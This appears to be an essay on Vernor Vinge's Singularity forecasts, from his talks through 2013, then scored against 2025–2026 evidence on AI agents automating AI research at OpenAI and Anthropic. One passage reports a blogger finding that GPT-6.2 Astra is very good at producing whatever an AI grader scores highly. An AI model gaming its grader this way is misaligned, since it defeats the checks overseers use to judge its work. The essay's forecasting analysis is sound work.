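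He gave no warning sign for the last of these, because it assumes that such disasters happen sooner or later despite the best planning. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements in space, which would protect the species and also provide evidence about what endangers a civilisation. Doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, but humanity has only one civilisation to observe. Hundreds of separate settlements could compare their histories by radio.

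Vinge saw the price of reaching orbit as the obstacle to space settlement. He put it at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram and wanted it cut at least tenfold. He had asked for the same reduction in Westlake, when Landis let each speaker choose one advance. He insisted that settlement was not a way to avoid the Singularity.

The talk also reversed a concession Vinge had made in 1998, when he found a "more level-headed view" of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. In the talk, he wrote that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In 2012 he still said that the future would be unintelligible even if a friend could visit it and report back. He gave no new argument for this stronger view.

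### Signs of the singularity

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, which Glenn Zorpette introduced under the title "Waiting for the Rapture". Vinge contributed *Signs of the singularity* (2008), which is catalogued under "digital gaia", among other subjects. Digital Gaia was now his name for the network of embedded devices, after Gaia, the idea of the Earth as a single living system.

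Gizmodo reproduced a passage in which researchers finally get an experiment right and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge gave two reasons for thinking this possible. One was the familiar comparison with the rise of humans among the animals. The other was malicious software, particularly the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in January 2003.

The Slammer worm was a better example than Greg Bear's story because it was real. It shows how quickly a finished program can take over existing, badly defended machines, but not how quickly a program could become more intelligent, because Slammer copied itself without improving the copies. A hard takeoff needs both rapid spread and rapid improvement, unless the first successful program is already superhuman when it starts to spread.

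### The 2010 talks

Vinge covered different parts of the subject in two 2010 talks. The first, *Technology and New Populisms*, hardly mentions superhuman machines. Vinge (2010) used the world of *Rainbows End* to explore what groups of people could do with networks of wearable and embedded computers. He proposed classifying these groups like animals, by size, lifespan, speed of response, weaknesses and "malignancy". Some would last only seconds. The largest, with up to billions of members, would be a kind of "over-creature".

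He worried about what he called Breakers, people who use technology to destroy, because breaking things is always easier than making them. He said that ten years earlier he would have expected them to cripple something like Wikipedia. Its success surprised him, and he now thought that a broad, good-natured public might give the Makers an edge. He also warned of the opposite case, where a government walls off a large country's network and a nationalist movement grows there until it dominates the policies that encouraged it.

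In *Species of Mind*, a talk given on 15 July 2010 at a conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) said that the Singularity was on schedule and repeated his range of 2005 to 2030. The largest computers could by then perform about a thousand trillion calculations per second, a hundred times the estimate for a human brain that Moravec had given in Ohio. Vinge said that hardware still seemed to be following the trend that Moravec had charted in a later book. He told the researchers in the audience that they would eventually achieve everything the optimists had hoped for, and that if they did not, the remaining problems would be revelations in themselves.

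He listed four routes, with Digital Gaia now separate and biological improvement of the brain, one of the original four, removed. He said biological life had its virtues but in this context "doesn't have legs". He was also less enthusiastic about IA than in 2005. He thought an abrupt version would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", though many enthusiasts regarded IA as the safe and comforting route.

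Vinge's greatest change was to the event he thought most resembled the Singularity. In 1993 it was the rise of humans, a single species that came to dominate the others. He later thought the Cambrian Explosion, in which a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years about half a billion years ago, might be a closer parallel. He thought the coming decades could bring as much variety in minds, unless the first to arrive blocked the rest. If that variety did appear, many successors would share the world, and people would have to find a place among them.

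He gave two reasons for hoping that they would. Humans, with their early enhancements, were among the first to arrive and might influence what followed. Later minds might also want to keep ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup", because disasters can happen to anyone. In 1993 he had struggled to say what a powerful being would gain from being kind to a weaker one, and the second reason is an answer. It gives ordinary humans little assurance, however, because a backup needs only enough people to restart civilisation, and they need not be free.

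### First movers, and the last word on dates

Two years later, in his Singularity Summit talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (Vinge 2012), Vinge said that humanity combined with the internet had a good chance of being the first superhuman mind. He had once looked down on crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of volunteers share a task online, but changed his view after seeing volunteers finish in about 100 hours an analysis that its organisers had expected to take a year. He said the world had seven billion "machines that can pass the Turing Test", and that hundreds of millions of them were already taking part.

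His examples were mostly tasks such as sorting astronomical images, which organisers can cut into small pieces. Designing a mind may be harder to divide. He valued this route mainly because it was human, and so might be able to guide the others safely. When a questioner asked how that would work in practice, Vinge admitted he was tempted not to answer, and said that working it out was one reason for needing something as clever as a group mind.

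| Route | 1993 | 1998 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate AI | First on the list | Not in his top four | Will fulfil the optimists' hopes | Going very well |
| IA | Probably easier than AI | Tied for third | Unsafe if abrupt | Going fine |
| People and networks | Progressing fastest | Tied for third, as a gentle takeoff | Offers hope of human guidance | Good chance of coming first |
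| Embedded devices | One sentence | First, as a very hard takeoff | A clear-cut, credible route | The one that frightens him most |
| Biology | A separate route | Still on the list | Dropped | Not discussed |

Digital Gaia frightened Vinge because it would make the physical world less dependable. He held up a ballpoint pen and remarked that everyone knew what would happen if he let go. He feared that if all objects ran on networked software, reality would be as stable as the financial markets, and he did not know how to stabilize either.

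He was more candid about dates than he had been in 1993. He said that at least half of a good case for any date rested on combining Moore's law with an estimate of the brain's computing power, and that "both of those numbers are highly dubious". Nobody had a good idea of the software needed, which added to the uncertainty. He noted that, on optimistic measures, sufficient hardware might first exist during the 2010s, and predicted "lots of fun surprises". He called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario for "the next few decades", which could extend well past 2030, though he did not withdraw his 1993 range.

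The list of nonfiction on Vinge's website ends with another talk called *Species of Mind*, which he gave at San Diego State University in 2013. The list omits the summit talk, so it is incomplete, and he may have discussed timing again elsewhere. When he died in March 2024, the thirty-year period he had predicted in Ohio had ended a year earlier, but the date range he had given to avoid ambiguity still had more than six years left.

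## How have the essay's predictions fared by 2026?

Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed at the end of March 2023 without anyone having created a superhuman mind. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model, two weeks earlier. It could write a competent essay or a short program, but it usually failed at software tasks that take a skilled person more than a few minutes.

Vinge's essay predicted "the creation of greater than human intelligence" within thirty years, by 2023, so on the plainest reading he was wrong. A defender could point to the abstract, where he wrote only that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence by then. On that wording he would be right if somebody later built such a mind with the methods and hardware of 2023. In 1996 he restated the forecast for computers with a deadline of 2026, which has only weeks left.

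Vinge's range of dates has held up better. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005, and it had not happened by then. His forecast that it would come by 2030 cannot be proved wrong for another four years.

Vinge also named symptoms that people should see on the way, some in the essay and some in his 1998 replies to critics.

| What Vinge expected or proposed | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
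|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence within thirty years (1993) | None by March 2023 | Wrong |
| Not before 2005 or after 2030 (1993) | None before 2005 | Open |
| Hardware levels off in the early 2000s if there is to be no Singularity (1993) | Clock speeds stalled, total computing power did not | The warning sign did not appear |
| Automation of higher and higher level jobs (1993) | AI agents finish nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | Under way |
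| True technological unemployment (1993) | Signs of trouble for young workers in exposed jobs, no general rise by 2025 | Not yet |
| Radical ideas quickly become commonplace (1993) | Some do, but the Singularity itself took decades | Mixed |
| Powerful systems best described in biological terms by about 2008 to 2013 (1998) | Developers train neural networks and then study them | Right, but late |
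| People and computers as chess teams (1993) | Teams beat programs for some years | Worked for a time |

These symptoms are weaker evidence than the date, because most of them would also appear if AI became very useful and then stopped improving.

### Hardware and grown software

Vinge quoted Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for climate research, passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2002, the first year of that range, and a single graphics chip passed it by about 2017. If Moravec's figure was right, more than twenty years went by after hardware matched the brain without a superhuman mind.

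The clock speed of ordinary processors stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, so manufacturers put many processors on each chip instead. This suited neural networks, whose many simple operations can run at the same time. Vinge's warning sign was a stall in overall performance, though, and total AI computing capacity has lately been doubling every seven months.

Of the signs Vinge gave in 1998, the move to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology has appeared most clearly. Developers choose the structure of a language model's network, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, so nobody writes its rules by hand. In 2012, within Vinge's window, a network trained this way won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers later described such networks in biological terms, as in *On the Biology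 of a Large Language Model*, a long study that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025 about one of the company's models.

Such systems also have faults that nobody intended. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. He also finds that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, conceded that more work was needed to make the new models "nice to work with".

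### Higher-level work

Vinge's examples of automation in 1993 were programs for algebra and computer-aided design, which spared people "low-level drudgery". He expected automation to take over higher-level work, and AI companies now measure how far this has happened in their own researchers' work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates the share of tasks that the company's coding agents completed on their own from March to October. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff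 may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Some of the rise could therefore come from better delegation.

METR measures the same progress from outside, using what it calls a time horizon. It gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people took. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

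The models did much worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works for code and mathematics but is hard to apply to questions such as which line of research to pursue next.

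The two sets of figures are far apart. METR usually quotes the length of task that a model completes half the time. On OpenAI's own work, agents completed just under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, which is at most a tenth of a working week. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, builds his case on this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tests a computer can mark leave out the mess of real work. He finds that at an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had predicted. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, with hardly any from Anthropic, which has released less detail but shows the strongest signs of acceleration.

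### Unemployment and the spread of ideas

The American unemployment rate stayed between 4% and 5% throughout 2025, so automation had not yet caused the lasting unemployment Vinge predicted.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to that of other workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. This fits Vinge's forecast, but it also fits a slower change in which young people train for different work, and it would take years of records to tell the two apart.

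Vinge's other economic sign was that the best research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers. OpenAI has not reached that point. Its staff's documented working time on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) grew by 77% between January and September, as the company hired people and moved others into this work.

Vinge's forecast that ideas would spread faster is harder to score, because nobody keeps a record of how long ideas take to spread. METR's time-horizon chart supports it. The chart first appeared in March 2025, and twenty months later Faisal called it the most famous chart in artificial intelligence. The idea of the Singularity spread more slowly. Vinge wrote that it would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs till the notion becomes a commonplace", and by 2026 it nearly had, but Good had published the central argument in 1965. Geoffrey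 Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, remarked in October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old and that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

### Chess teams

Vinge's proposal for human-computer chess teams got a fair test in June 1998, when Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, two of the world's best players, played a match in León, Spain, each with the help of a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The computers removed most of Kasparov's advantage, which was in calculation.

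In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and programs. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than a specialised chess supercomputer, as Vinge had hoped. Two American amateurs with three computers won. They had learned which program to trust in which kind of position, and this mattered more than playing strength.

This advantage lasted perhaps fifteen years. Chess programs kept improving, and a person who overrules one today is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where games last months and players may use computers, nearly every game at the top level ends in a draw.

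AI research may be at an earlier point on the same path as chess, with people choosing the direction and agents doing a growing share of the work. One OpenAI researcher told the company that he thought he was better than AI at seeing which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so programs could improve by playing themselves millions of times, whereas nobody can score a research idea until somebody has tried it.

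### Has the runaway begun?

By August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. In a public document that month, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

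METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

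There are several reasons for caution about the figure:

- It depends on the choice of models. METR gets only 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other reasonable choices, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. At OpenAI, iXBT gives progress of 16.4 index points a year since August 2025 against Epoch's general trend of 14, a ratio of about 1.2.
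- The index is a statistical construction, so twice as many points a year need not mean twice the progress in any other sense. It also covers tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones AI does best.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. In quick polls, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

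Even if the doubling were certain, it would be only one step, and Vinge's runaway requires each step to come sooner than the last. Opinions differ on whether more steps will follow. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. He also points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but said that it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

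The strongest case so far for a possible intelligence explosion is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 28 September 2026). Its signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Chan and colleagues argue that a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions because developers can run many copies of an AI researcher at once. Years of progress might then take months.

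Dong Jing, a journalist at the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, gives the central calculation in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. It uses r to measure the returns to research effort, and progress feeds on itself if r is above 1. Past data from three areas of AI research suggest values between about 1.2 and 1.9. If research were fully automated and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

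If r is the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of total research effort, as is usual in this literature, the range corresponds to d between about 1.8 and 1.4 in the earlier model of successive doublings, which means a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was still too weak for a runaway, but they were estimating how much AI helps now, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the last human tasks can be automated. The values of r also come from years when people did the research and computing grew quickly, so they may not hold when AI does the research and computing grows slowly.

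InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), drawing on Axios, lists reasons the signatories themselves give for why an intelligence explosion might not happen: limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate fully, and diminishing returns to research.

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see the first stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools that people use, much like a spreadsheet in place of paper. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but differed on how soon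 it might come, and the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth. The interviews took place in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

Forecasts from people at AI companies fall within Vinge's range. Lermen (2026) records that Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and that Pachocki expected a fully automated research system in 2028. Lermen advises reading such statements in context, since they come from companies that sell the technology. Both forecasts also concern automated research, while Vinge's event requires a further step, from machines that can do the work of AI researchers to minds that surpass people generally. If Clark is right about 2028, that step would have to happen within two years to fall within Vinge's range.

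### What would count as superhuman

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Vinge would not have counted this as the Singularity, since computers already far surpassed people at arithmetic in 1993. A person with a very good assistant would not have been enough either, because Vinge thought that a person with a good workstation already excelled at written intelligence tests.

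Vinge's standard was higher, since in the essay the change begins when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and in 2001 he described it in terms of where the creative impetus comes from. This suggests asking who supplies the ideas. OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some who worked on the first stage had developed solutions jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. According to McCandlish's summary, METR likewise concluded that AI by itself cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

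A laboratory could test whether people still lead research in a field by giving two teams the same computing power and letting people choose the research directions in only one. If the team without human direction did as well over a year or more, people would no longer be leading in that field. Vinge's full claim would require the same result in fields where answers are slow to check, such as biology or economic policy. The test would not show whether the machine's mind was better or only faster. To show that it was better, experts would have to study its ideas for years and still find that they could not follow them or could not have found them themselves.

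Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence that build on human minds are harder to judge, because people remain part of the result. By 2005 he was calling humanity as a whole a greater-than-human source of wisdom. Under a definition that loose, the Singularity happened long ago. A fair judgment of whether it arrives by 2030 requires a test fixed beforehand.

OpenAI's survey gives a rough idea of how far AI still is from meeting Vinge's condition. The company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the people on their team. A laboratory that could give up all of its people and lose nothing would have met the condition in its own field.
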